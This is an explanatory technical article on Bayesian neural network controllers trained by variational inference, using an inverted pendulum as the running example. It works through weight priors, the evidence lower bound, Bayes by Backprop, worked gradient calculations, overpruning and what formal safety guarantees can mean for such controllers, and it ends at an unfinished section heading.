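# Bayesian neural network controllers trained by variational inference: weight priors, posterior uncertainty and safety

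## What is a Bayesian neural network controller, and what can "safe" mean for it?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) controller is a neural network that steers a physical or simulated system and has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Each draw from this distribution gives an ordinary network that maps the system's current state, or an observation of it, to an action. Such a function is called a controller or, in machine learning, a policy. Researchers have built BNN controllers for simulated cars, balancing tasks and insulin dosing, hoping to use disagreement among the draws to detect situations that the training data did not cover. But a distribution over controllers usually includes some bad ones, so it is not obvious what it would mean to call the whole distribution safe.

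### A pendulum and its controller

The inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its pivot must keep upright, is a standard test in control engineering. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a simplified version. Its state x consists of two numbers, the angle θ from upright (in radians) and the angular velocity ω. The action u is a torque, which the simulation limits to between −1 and 1. A dynamics function f gives the next state from the current state and action, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), in steps of 0.05 seconds. With the constants that Lechner and colleagues chose, and with the rod less than a quarter turn from upright, the dynamics come to roughly

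ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.47 · (θ(t) + u(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.05 · ω(t+1)

(The published formula omits the time step from the gravity term, apparently by mistake. If the formula were used as written, gravity would add 4.9 radians per second in one step at the edge of the starting region, and no permitted torque could hold the rod.) Gravity pushes the rod harder the more it leans, and the strongest permitted torque can hold it only up to a lean of about 1 radian. Runs start within 30 degrees of upright and at low speed. A state is unsafe once the angle reaches 0.9 radians, about 52 degrees, or the speed reaches 2 radians per second.

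The controller is tiny. It has two inputs, sixteen hidden units and one output:

u = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has 65 weights, counting the constants b₁ and b₂. The controller and the pendulum form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state the controller receives next. Small errors can therefore build up and carry the system into states that never appeared in training.

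### From fixed weights to a distribution

Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w that the designer assumes before seeing any data. The data D might be pairs of states and the actions that a competent driver took in them. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how probable those actions would be if w were the right weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

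p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one. For a continuous action such as a torque, the usual likelihood is a normal distribution centred on the network's output (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*). Weights then have high posterior probability if they give small squared errors on the data and are not too improbable under the prior.

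Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of practical size. Variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution fitted by optimisation, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. For the pendulum, that means fitting 130 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 65 weights. Some networks are only partly random. Lechner and colleagues also trained versions with fixed weights in the first layer.

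The spread of the posterior is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) defines as uncertainty that comes from having too little data to determine the underlying system. More data does not remove noise, such as a sensor misreading the angle or a human driver steering differently on two identical stretches of road. A BNN represents noise in the likelihood and epistemic uncertainty in the distribution over weights. When Blundell and colleagues fitted networks to noisy points from a curve, the Bayesian network's range of predictions widened where there were no points, while an ordinary network's stayed narrow around one arbitrary continuation of the curve.

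### Why engineers wanted such controllers

An ordinary network returns an action for any input, even a very unusual one, without indicating how uncertain that choice is. Blundell and colleagues gave three reasons for putting distributions on weights: less overfitting, averaging over many models with little computation, and a more systematic way for a learning agent to try new actions. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure of uncertainty that a self-driving car could use on the road, for instance to slow down or return control to a person. In their review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) credit Bayesian methods with gains in data efficiency, generalisation, interpretability and safety.

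Karacelik's (2025) review, *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control*, describes an artificial pancreas by Chen and colleagues in which a Bayesian neural network maps glucose readings directly to insulin doses. On virtual patients, it improved on a deterministic network by 2.94 to 9.07 per cent in keeping blood glucose within the normal range. But Karacelik notes that most of the studies in the review did not test their models far outside the training data, where a measure of uncertainty would matter most.

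### Bayesian controllers and Bayesian models

The artificial pancreas is something of an exception, because in much of learning-based control the Bayesian network models the system instead of controlling it. The network takes a state and an action and predicts what happens next, and a separate planner or policy uses the prediction. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2016) fits a BNN to recorded transitions, with an extra random input to represent noise, and then searches for a policy using that model. *VIME* (2016), an exploration method, also trains a BNN on the dynamics, and rewards the agent for experience that shifts the distribution over weights. More recently, *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) puts a Bayesian model inside a controller that plans several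 steps ahead, and in *BC-MPPI* (2025) the BNN stands in for the safety constraints while a sampling-based controller picks the actions.

Results do not automatically carry over between Bayesian dynamics models and Bayesian controllers. If a dynamics model has a wide posterior, the data do not determine what the pendulum will do after a given torque, and a planner can respond by avoiding such states. In a controller, a wide posterior means the data do not determine which torque to apply, but the controller must still choose one, possibly without a planner to fall back on.

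### Four ways to act on a distribution

The simplest option is to set every weight to its posterior mean and run the resulting ordinary network. The controller is then deterministic, and the spread of the posterior does not affect its actions.

A designer can instead draw many sets of weights, pass the state through each network and average the outputs, as *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence* (2024) does for steering a vehicle. The average can differ from the output of a network with the mean weights, because ReLU is not linear. For example, if a single ReLU unit has an input of 1 and a weight drawn from a standard normal distribution, the mean weight of 0 gives an output of 0, but the average output over many draws is about 0.4. Michelmore and colleagues use a related rule in which the network sorts steering angles into bins and the car applies the most likely bin, so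 their policy is deterministic too.

The other options put the randomness into the action. The controller can draw its weights once at the start of a run and keep them. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, do this with Gaussian noise around a trained network's weights, and point out that the same state then always leads to the same action within a run. Or the controller can draw new weights at every step, which is how Lechner and colleagues define a BNN policy. Blundell and colleagues also draw new weights for each decision in their exploration experiments, but in those problems one decision did not affect the situation the next one faced, so there was no closed loop.

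In a closed loop, the motion depends greatly on whether the controller keeps one sampled network or draws a new one at each step. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied a point that moves according to the output of a randomly initialised network. The point at first travels in nearly a straight line if the network is held fixed, but if a new network is drawn at each step, it wanders like a random walk and its long-run positions have a heavy-tailed distribution. The networks were untrained, in effect draws from a prior, and draws from a posterior should normally agree with each other more.

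How often the controller draws a network from the posterior also changes the risk. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of draws would topple the pendulum and the rest would hold it up indefinitely. If the controller draws once per run, 99.9 per cent of runs are safe, however long they last. If it draws at every step, and one bad draw is enough to cause a fall, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps (50 seconds) is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, because one bad torque will often do little harm before the next draw corrects it. In that case, frequent redrawing may be safer than keeping a bad network for a whole run.

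### When averaging is the dangerous choice

Averaging is often cautious, but it can produce an unsafe action. Michelmore and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of the road. Its controller gives equal probability to steering left and steering right, either of which would avoid the obstacle. The mean of the two, which is the best choice under a squared-error criterion, is to drive straight into it.

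The same thing can happen during training. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle, and the 100 demonstrations were split equally between left and right. A network trained to imitate them with squared error pushed the block forward, into the obstacle. A Bayesian version would not necessarily help. With a normal likelihood, the weights that best fit an even split output the middle action, and more demonstrations would only concentrate the posterior there. Networks drawn from that posterior would then all push the block into the obstacle, with little disagreement to signal a problem. An output divided into bins, like that of Michelmore and colleagues, avoids this problem because it can put half of the probability on each side.

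Drawing new weights at every step does not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the car is 20 steps from the obstacle, moves 0.2 metres sideways at each step, and must be 2 metres to one side when it arrives. If it draws one network and keeps it, it ends up 4 metres to the left or right. If it picks a side afresh at each step, the moves mostly cancel, and it gets clear only about 4 per cent of the time. A real controller would probably do better, since the view changes as the car drifts and one side starts to look preferable, but it would still tend to switch between sides.

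How often this matters depends on whether the plausible actions form one group or several. In *SafePath* (2025), a study of route choice for self-driving cars, averaging the candidate paths led to fewer collisions than picking one at random, although the study warns that averaging may smooth out a necessary swerve. Separate groups can also be hard to detect from current actions alone. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) shows cases in which the current actions overlap even though the demonstrations later follow distinct paths. An alternative to averaging, used in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), is to keep the groups separate and choose between them, favouring a likely option that is also feasible. In one of the paper's test scenes, the robot reached a goal with this filter, but collided with no filter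 and came to a stop with two other filters.

### Three meanings of "safe"

The weakest of the three claims is that, for every input in some region, the network's output stays out of a forbidden set. Lechner and colleagues ask whether this holds for every network whose weights lie in a given set, and one can also ask for the probability that it holds for a randomly drawn network. The claim doesn't cover what happens after the action. For example, the pendulum's controller could always push towards upright and still let the rod fall. At a lean of 0.5 radians, a torque of −0.3 pushes in the right direction, but the rod's velocity away from upright still grows by about 0.09 radians per second at each step, and the rod falls if the torque stays that weak.

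The next safety claim is about the closed loop over a limited time. Michelmore and colleagues define probabilistic safety as the probability that the system stays within a safe set at every step from 0 to T. Their car has a deterministic policy, so the randomness comes from things like traffic and weather, whereas a controller that samples its weights adds its own randomness. A probability estimated under one way of choosing actions should therefore not be quoted for another, and a probability for 30 seconds does not cover what happens afterward. Even so, this is more than most work on learned driving offers. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public papers report empirical improvements rather than formal guarantees.

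Sure safety, the strongest claim, requires every run from every permitted starting state to avoid the unsafe states for all time. Lechner and colleagues argue that critical systems need it, because a 99.9 per cent guarantee is not enough for a car deployed in the millions. With one million cars, that guarantee would allow about a thousand failures. They let the weights change at every step, so their version covers every possible sequence of draws, including a single draw kept throughout. Proving that each fixed draw is safe would not be enough, because two controllers that are each safe alone can be unsafe when a system switches between them. The guarantee applies only to the assumed equations, so a proof for this pendulum does not automatically cover one with a heavier rod.

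A BNN controller with normally distributed weights will usually fail this test. A normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, however remote, including weights that push the rod the wrong way. The chance of drawing such weights many times in a row may be tiny but is not zero. Lechner and colleagues therefore limit the draws to a range around each weight's mean, and try to prove that the system is safe for every possible draw within that range.

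## How does variational inference produce a distribution over the weights?

Variational inference looks for the simple distribution closest to the posterior, and needs only the prior, the likelihood and ordinary gradients to do so.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule makes it easy to compare two sets of weights: whichever has the larger product of likelihood and prior is more probable. To find the probability of a whole range of weights, however, one also needs the denominator p(D), which adds up that product over every possible network:

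p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) · p(w) dw

For the pendulum's controller, this integral has 65 dimensions. A grid with only ten values per weight would have 10⁶⁵ points, and each would require running a different network on all the data.

For some simpler controllers, the posterior can be written as an exact formula. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and both the prior and the noise are normal, the posterior is normal too. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks have no such formula because their output depends nonlinearly on the weights. Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoid computing the integral in Bayes' rule by moving through weight space and visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but they need many passes over the data.

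### From Bayes' rule to an objective

Let q(w) be the simple distribution. Its KL divergence from another distribution p is the average of ln q(w) − ln p(w) over draws from q, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Putting Bayes' rule in place of the posterior gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = E[ln q(w) − ln p(w | D)]

= E[ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

= KL(q ‖ prior) − E[ln p(D | w)] + ln p(D)

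where E is an average over draws of w from q. The last term, ln p(D), is the integral that nobody can compute, but it is the same for every q. Training can therefore ignore it and minimise the rest:

F = KL(q ‖ prior) − E[ln p(D | w)]

Because a KL divergence is never negative, −F is at most ln p(D), the log of the evidence. Many papers therefore describe minimising F as maximising the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO.

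The likelihood term in F would, on its own, shrink q onto the single best-fitting set of weights. The KL term counters this by pulling q toward the prior, which q would match if the likelihood term were removed.

This KL divergence heavily penalises a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalises one that misses part of the posterior. For instance, reordering the pendulum controller's sixteen hidden units changes the weights but not the actions, so the posterior has about 21 trillion equivalent copies of each solution, and a normal q will usually cover only one. Missing the other copies is harmless in itself, but the same light penalty can make q too narrow, and Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty.

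### The price of a precise weight

The usual choice for q, with an independent normal distribution for each weight, is called a mean-field Gaussian. If the fitted weight has mean m and standard deviation sq, and the prior has mean zero and standard deviation sp, the KL divergence for that weight is

ln(sp/sq) + (sq² + m²)/(2sp²) − 1/2

The total is the sum over all weights. The first term grows as the fitted distribution becomes narrower than the prior, and the second grows as the fitted mean moves away from zero or the fitted spread increases. A weight with m = −0.5, sq = 0.2 and sp = 1 contributes about 1.25. Reducing sq to 0.02 raises this to about 3.54.

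Hinton and van Camp (1993) reached an equivalent formula in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* by treating the problem as one of communication. A sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct the outputs. A good network keeps the combined length of the weights and errors short.

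Vague weights take few bits to send. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from each weight's distribution, and transmits that value. Once the receiver has the whole transmission, it can rerun the training, recover the distributions and work out which random bits the sender used. The receiver has gained those bits as extra information, so they do not count towards the message length. The remaining length is exactly the KL divergence, about 1.8 bits for the weight above.

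Hinton and van Camp could compute the exact expected error only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. The pendulum's controller has that form, but most networks do not.

### Bayes by Backprop

In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, Graves (2011) estimated the expected error from random draws of the weights instead of computing exact integrals, a method that works for almost any network. His estimate of how the error changes with a weight's variance relied on an approximation, which Blundell and colleagues removed in their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop.

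They write each weight as w = m + s · ε, where s is its standard deviation (sq above) and ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Once ε is fixed, w is an ordinary function of m and s, and training can calculate how the loss responds to each. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a separate ε for every weight.
2. Form the weights w = m + s · ε, which gives one ordinary network.
3. Run that network on the data and compute the loss, ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w).
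4. Find the gradient for each weight by backpropagation. Use it for m as it stands and for s after multiplying by ε, and add the terms in which m and s affect the loss directly.
5. Move m and s a small distance against their gradients.

To keep s positive, the program stores a number ρ and sets s = ln(1 + e^ρ). Blundell and colleagues found that each training iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout, which randomly switches off units.

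The loss in step 3 estimates the KL divergence from the same draw that it uses for the likelihood. A program can use the exact formula instead, but Blundell and colleagues found that neither option performed better. The sampled version also works with priors for which the divergence has no convenient formula, such as a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction, still uses such a mixture, with default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5.

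### One step by hand

For example, suppose a controller has one weight, w, and its action is u = w · x. The only demonstration has input x = 1 and action −1. Under the likelihood, actions vary around the controller's output with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prior is standard normal, and the fitted distribution starts at m = −0.5 and s = 0.2.

Suppose the noise draw is ε = 0.5. The weight is then −0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = −0.4. The action is also −0.4, which misses the demonstration by 0.6. The gradient of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the weight is 0.6/0.5² = 2.4. The gradient with respect to the mean is also 2.4, and the gradient with respect to the spread is 2.4 · 0.5 = 1.2. The KL term's exact gradients are m/sp² for the mean and s/sp² − 1/s for the spread.

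| Source of the gradient | Mean m | Spread s |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| KL term | −0.5 | −4.8 |
| Total | 1.9 | −3.6 |

Training moves against the gradient, so the mean decreases, towards −1, and the spread increases. The likelihood pulls the mean towards the demonstration much harder than the prior pulls it back to zero. For the spread, the likelihood favours narrowing, because this particular noise draw made the error worse. But the KL term is four times stronger here, since a spread of 0.2 is expensive under a prior with a spread of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves to −0.69. The spread, which the program adjusts through ρ, rises only to about 0.21. (The sampled KL would give totals of 2.0 and −4.0, with the same directions.)

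This controller has one weight and no ReLU, so its posterior can be calculated exactly and used to check where training should end up. The posterior's precision (one divided by its variance) is the prior's precision plus the demonstration's, or 1 + 1/0.5² = 5. The posterior has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Gradients from single draws are noisy, and some point the wrong way, but on average they lead to these values.

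The example also shows the error in Graves's approximation, which replaces the curvature of the loss with the squared gradient. At the starting point, the likelihood should contribute 2 to the variance gradient. His approximation gives 2.88 for this draw and 2.32 on average, so it tends to make the distribution slightly too narrow. As he notes, the approximation improves as the network fits the data better.

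### Where the demonstrations come from

Computing the likelihood requires examples of good actions, which often come from another controller. In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and plans again. They simulated their nonlinear systems under this controller, recorded pairs of states and actions, and used variational inference to fit a network with sixteen hidden ReLU units and a normal prior on every weight. *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence* used a simpler, tuned PID controller, which corrects an error according to its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The PID controller drove several laps of one track in a racing simulator, and the Bayesian network learned to predict its steering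 from distance measurements.

When the demonstrator is itself a controller, the "action noise" in the likelihood often has little to do with randomness in its actions. A model predictive controller normally chooses the same action whenever it is in the same state, so the noise term mainly represents how closely the network should match the controller's actions. A PID controller can steer differently for two identical sensor readings because its output also depends on past errors. These differences act as noise if the network's only input is the current reading.

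A posterior fitted to demonstrations describes which networks would imitate the demonstrator, and these may not be safe. If the demonstrator takes corners too fast, more laps will concentrate the posterior on networks that do the same. A good demonstrator causes a different problem, because it keeps the system away from dangerous states and so rarely shows how to recover from them. Recordings of a pendulum that stays near upright, for example, contain few recoveries from a lean of 0.8 radians. In such states, the network's actions depend largely on the prior and on how the network extrapolates.

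### Noise, KL weight and the width of the posterior

Suppose that the one-weight controller has n demonstrations, all with input 1, and assumes action noise with standard deviation a. Suppose also that the program multiplies the KL term by a factor β, which should be 1 according to the derivation above. The spread at the end of training then satisfies

1/s² = 1/sp² + n/(β · a²)

With one demonstration and β = 1, reducing the assumed noise from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the spread from 0.45 to 0.10, although the data are the same. Keeping the noise at 0.5 and setting β to 0.1 reduces the spread to 0.16. β and a² appear in the formula only as the product β · a², so reducing the weight of the KL term has the same effect as assuming that the demonstrations are less noisy. This also holds for full-sized networks if the noise is normal with a fixed variance.

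A posterior can give good predictions even if its width is wrong. Hinton and van Camp observe that in weight decay, where each weight has a single value, only the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance matters, and they recommend choosing it by testing on held-out data. For the one-weight controller, that ratio also determines the posterior mean, but not the spread. A prior spread of 1 with noise of 0.5 and a prior spread of 0.1 with noise of 0.05 both give a mean of −0.8, but the second posterior is ten times narrower. A designer who tests only the mean controller cannot tell the two posteriors apart, but an alarm based on disagreement among the draws would behave very differently under each.

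Ordinary programming choices can change β by accident. Training usually processes the data in batches, and Graves explains that each of B batches should carry only 1/B of the KL term, because the weights need describing only once for the whole dataset. If a program omits this factor with 100 demonstrations in 100 batches, the one-weight controller ends up with a spread of 0.45 instead of 0.05, as if it had seen only one demonstration. Blundell and colleagues distribute the KL term unevenly, giving about half of it to the first batch and halving the share for each later batch. The shares still add up to one, so the overall objective does not change.

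A more subtle mistake is to add the full KL term to the mean squared error, the default loss in many regression programs. Taking the mean divides the summed squared error by the number of demonstrations, n, which implies a noise variance of n/2. With 1,000 demonstrations, the implied standard deviation is about 22, although the torque can only range from −1 to 1. The one-weight posterior then has a spread of 0.58 however many demonstrations there are, so the spread no longer shows how much the controller has learned.

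A large number of demonstrations can make the posterior too narrow. The likelihood treats the demonstrations as independent, but successive states of a pendulum are nearly identical. Sampling the same run ten times as often makes the posterior about three times narrower, even though it adds very little information.

### Controllers trained by reward

When a controller learns by trial and error, the data may not include correct actions to use in the likelihood. One solution is to apply the likelihood to rewards. Blundell and colleagues tested an agent that had to decide whether to eat mushrooms, some of them poisonous, from a description of each one. Its network predicted the reward from the description and a possible action. The data were the rewards the agent had received, and the posterior represented uncertainty about rewards it had not yet seen. The agent chose actions by comparing the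 predicted rewards, so the network did not output actions directly.

*BBQ-Networks* (2016) uses the same training method in an agent that conducts task-oriented dialogues. Deep Q-learning adds a problem, because the training targets include the network's own estimate of future reward. These targets change as the network learns, whereas Bayes' rule assumes fixed observations.

Other methods do not place a distribution over the policy's weights. ObjectRL's *Example 3*, a tutorial for a reinforcement learning library, reports a clear improvement from using Bayesian neural networks to estimate future reward, but lists a Bayesian policy only as a possible extension. In *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, the Bayesian neural network models the system, so the likelihood applies to transitions instead of actions. That paper also replaces the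 KL divergence with a related measure, because the replacement usually gave better results than standard variational inference.

Reward can also replace the log-likelihood. If R(w) is the expected total reward of a controller with weights w, training can minimise KL(q ‖ prior) − E[R(w)]/τ, where the designer chooses the constant τ. The resulting distribution favours controllers with high reward, but its spread does not measure ignorance. The distribution would still have a spread even if the designer knew the reward of every controller exactly, and a larger τ would generally make it wider.

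Lechner and colleagues specify priors for their controllers and define a policy's aim as earning the highest expected reward. They do not specify a likelihood, so it is hard to say what the width of the posteriors represents. They also sketch a way to improve a policy safely, in which reward gradients change only the mean weights. The spread of the weight distribution after such an update comes from earlier training and does not reflect the new experience.

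### Newer training methods

The basic method is still in use. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026), for example, applies a mean-field Gaussian and the same objective to spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Much of the recent work tries to make the optimisation faster or less noisy.

An established way to reduce the noise, described in intsystems' *variational inference* documentation, is to sample the total input to each unit instead of every weight. If the weights are independent and normal, that total is also normal, and its mean and variance are easy to calculate. For the first layer of the pendulum's controller, this takes 16 random numbers for each training example instead of 48. The noise is then independent across the examples in a batch, so it partly cancels out in the gradient.

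Natural-gradient methods adjust the direction and size of each step according to how much it changes the distribution. Moving a mean by 0.1 hardly alters a distribution with a spread of 1 but completely changes one with a spread of 0.01, and an ordinary gradient step does not account for this difference. For normal distributions, the update moves the precision towards the prior's precision plus the curvature of the loss, then divides the mean's gradient by the new precision. In the one-weight example, the prior's precision is 1 and the curvature is 4, so a full step sets the precision to 5. The average gradient for the mean is 1.5, and dividing it by 5 moves the mean from −0.5 to −0.8, so a single step reaches the exact posterior.

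Real networks need smaller steps, because their curvature varies from place to place and the program can only estimate it. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) uses iVON, an algorithm that keeps running averages of the gradient and the curvature. *Optimization Guarantees for Square-Root Natural-Gradient Variational Inference* (2025) gives theoretical guarantees for a variant of natural gradient descent. For networks that learn from a stream of data, *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) cites an online version, BONG, and the extended Kalman filter, which uses a formula to update an approximate posterior.

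*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) changes the family of distributions instead. It writes each layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts distributions on their entries. For a layer with 256 inputs and 128 outputs, a mean-field Gaussian needs 65,536 numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 3,072 entries in total, each with its own distribution. Weights that share an entry also vary together, which a mean-field Gaussian does not allow. The pendulum's controller is too small for this method to reduce the number of parameters much, but the reduction could be large in a network that steers from camera images.

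## What does a narrow Gaussian prior do to the controller?

A Gaussian prior centred on zero makes small weights more probable than large ones, and a narrow one makes large weights almost impossible. The narrow prior pulls each weight's fitted mean towards zero and limits how widely its fitted distribution can spread. In a controller, mean weights closer to zero usually produce weaker actions. Narrower distributions make the sampled networks agree more closely, whether or not the data justify that agreement.

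### The priors in the main safety experiments

Lechner and colleagues trained two networks for each of three test systems. The first has random weights from the second layer on and a prior written N(0, 0.1). The second has random weights throughout and a prior written N(0, 0.05). For the pendulum, the first network has 17 random weights and the second has 65.

Statisticians usually put the variance second in this notation, while many programs expect the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues reuse the notation without explaining it. In the README for the published code, Lechner and colleagues give 0.1 and 0.05 as standard deviations, which removes most of the doubt. However, the README describes the networks' weights and does not mention the prior. If the numbers were variances, the prior standard deviations would be about 0.32 and 0.22.

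One standard deviation also describes a whole trained network, which is odd because ordinary variational inference fits a separate one for each weight. The safety proofs likewise let every weight vary by the same amount around its mean, and they express that amount as a multiple of "the weight's standard deviation". Perhaps training adjusted only the means and left the standard deviations at a chosen value. If so, the standard deviation is a design setting, and more demonstrations would not change it.

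### One weight, four priors

The effect of prior width is easiest to see in the one-weight controller, u = w · x. Suppose it has ten demonstrations, all with input 1, the assumed action noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the weight that best fits the demonstrations is −1. The data precision is then 10/0.5² = 40. As before, the prior and data precisions add, and the posterior mean is −1 times the data's share of the total precision.

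| Prior standard deviation | Prior variance | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from the best fit, in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.085 | 8.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The narrow priors reduce the controller's uncertainty while moving its weights away from the values that fit the data best. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the weight that best fits the demonstrations lies 8.5 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean, so sampling would almost never produce it. If the input were the pendulum's lean, a weight of −1 would just cancel gravity, while a weight of −0.29 would leave 71 per cent of it uncancelled. Nearly all the sampled controllers would apply similar torques, too weak to stop the rod from falling.

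Bayes' rule is working correctly here. If a designer knew that the weight was within a few tenths of zero, ten noisy demonstrations should not override that knowledge. But designers rarely know this about a network's weights, and they often choose the prior for convenience.

Enough data will overcome the prior. The posterior mean reaches −0.9 when the data precision is nine times the prior precision. This takes 3 demonstrations if the prior standard deviation is 1, but 225 if it is 0.1 and 900 if it is 0.05.

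### From weights to torques

In a full network, the same prior on every weight has a less obvious effect on the actions. Take the pendulum's controller and give every weight a prior standard deviation s. At the input (1, 0), a lean of 1 radian with no velocity, each hidden unit receives the sum of one weight and one constant, which has variance 2s². ReLU removes the negative half, leaving a mean square of s². Multiplying by an output weight gives a variance of s⁴ for each unit. Adding the sixteen units and the output constant gives

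variance of u = 16s⁴ + s²

The torque's standard deviation is therefore about 0.11 when s is 0.1 and about 4.1 when s is 1. Permitted torques run only from −1 to 1, so the wide prior mostly produces controllers that apply full torque in one direction or the other, while the narrow prior produces controllers that apply very little.

The narrow prior also favours controllers that ignore the state. When s is 0.1, the output constant, which is the same whether the rod is upright or falling, contributes 86 per cent of the variance.

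| Prior standard deviation of every weight | Standard deviation of the torque at a lean of 1 radian | Typical change in torque from upright to that lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.026 |
| 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Holding the rod at a lean of 1 radian requires the torque to change by 1, about 38 times the typical change when s is 0.1.

Training can still find such a controller, at a price. Suppose the network is to produce u = −θ, which just cancels gravity. Eight hidden units can respond to leans on one side and eight to leans on the other, each through one incoming and one outgoing weight of size 0.35. Moving those 32 means away from zero adds 2 to the KL term if the prior standard deviation is 1, but 200 if it is 0.1 and 800 if it is 0.05. (Other arrangements of the weights are somewhat cheaper, but the ratios between the priors stay the same.)

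Whether a better fit to the data outweighs the KL penalty depends on the number of demonstrations and the assumed noise. If a typical demonstrated torque is 0.3 and the noise standard deviation is 0.5, matching a demonstration instead of outputting zero improves the log-likelihood by 0.18. Offsetting a KL penalty of 200 would then take more than 1,100 demonstrations. With an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.1, 45 would be enough.

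A network with a fixed first layer can partly avoid the KL penalty on large weights, because only its output layer counts towards the KL term. Doubling the first-layer weights and biases doubles the hidden values, since ReLU scales with its input, so halving the mean output weights leaves the mean action unchanged. However, the actions become noisier because the larger hidden values amplify the spread of the output weights.

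The pendulum networks that Lechner and colleagues trained evidently learned to push hard enough, because both kinds were proved safe for some range of weights. In the network with random weights throughout, at least some of the means must therefore lie far outside the prior's likely range.

### Hidden units that training switches off

Variational inference can also leave part of a network unused. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted networks with 50 hidden units to six small regression datasets, using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. On the Boston house-price dataset, training effectively switched off 39 of the 50 units. For each of these 39, the posterior over the output weight was concentrated near zero, and the posterior over the incoming weights matched the prior.

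This outcome lowers the KL term. Once a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the predictions, so they can return to the prior and stop adding to the KL term. The Boston data have 13 inputs plus a constant, so fixing one output weight near zero frees 14 incoming weights. In the pendulum controller it frees only three, so the saving is smaller.

Trippe and Turner regard pruning as a defect of the approximation. With few data, a Bayesian network should be unsure about most output weights, not confident that they are zero. In the Boston experiment, predictions got worse late in training even on the training data, which is a sign of underfitting. Pruning can still look like an advantage when it barely affects accuracy. Trippe and Turner mention the digit-recognition network of Blundell and colleagues, whose error rose only from 1.24 to 1.39 per cent when 98 per cent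 of its weights were removed.

To rule out poor optimisation, Trippe and Turner generated data from a random network with 50 hidden units and started training at the true weights, with small spreads around them. Many units still switched off, although fewer did with 100 data points than with 5. The remaining units produced functions with a few distinct steps, unlike the smoother functions that generated the data.

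A simpler approximation that learns the means but fixes one spread for all weights of a given type cannot prune in this way. It predicted better than the mean-field Gaussian on four of the six datasets, though most of the differences were small. Trippe and Turner tuned the prior width for both methods on held-out data, so a badly chosen prior is unlikely to explain the result. If Lechner and colleagues did fix the spreads of their networks, they would have avoided overpruning too, but the spreads would not have responded to the data.

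A narrow prior further reduces the training penalty for an unused hidden unit. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a unit whose weights all match the prior adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the torque at input (1, 0). Training has to suppress that noise by narrowing the posterior over the output weight. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the same unit adds noise of only 0.01, so all its weights can return to the prior with almost no effect on the fit. A pendulum controller can probably balance the rod with a few active units, but having fewer active units limits how much the sampled networks can differ in unfamiliar states.

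### Why very wide networks ignore the data

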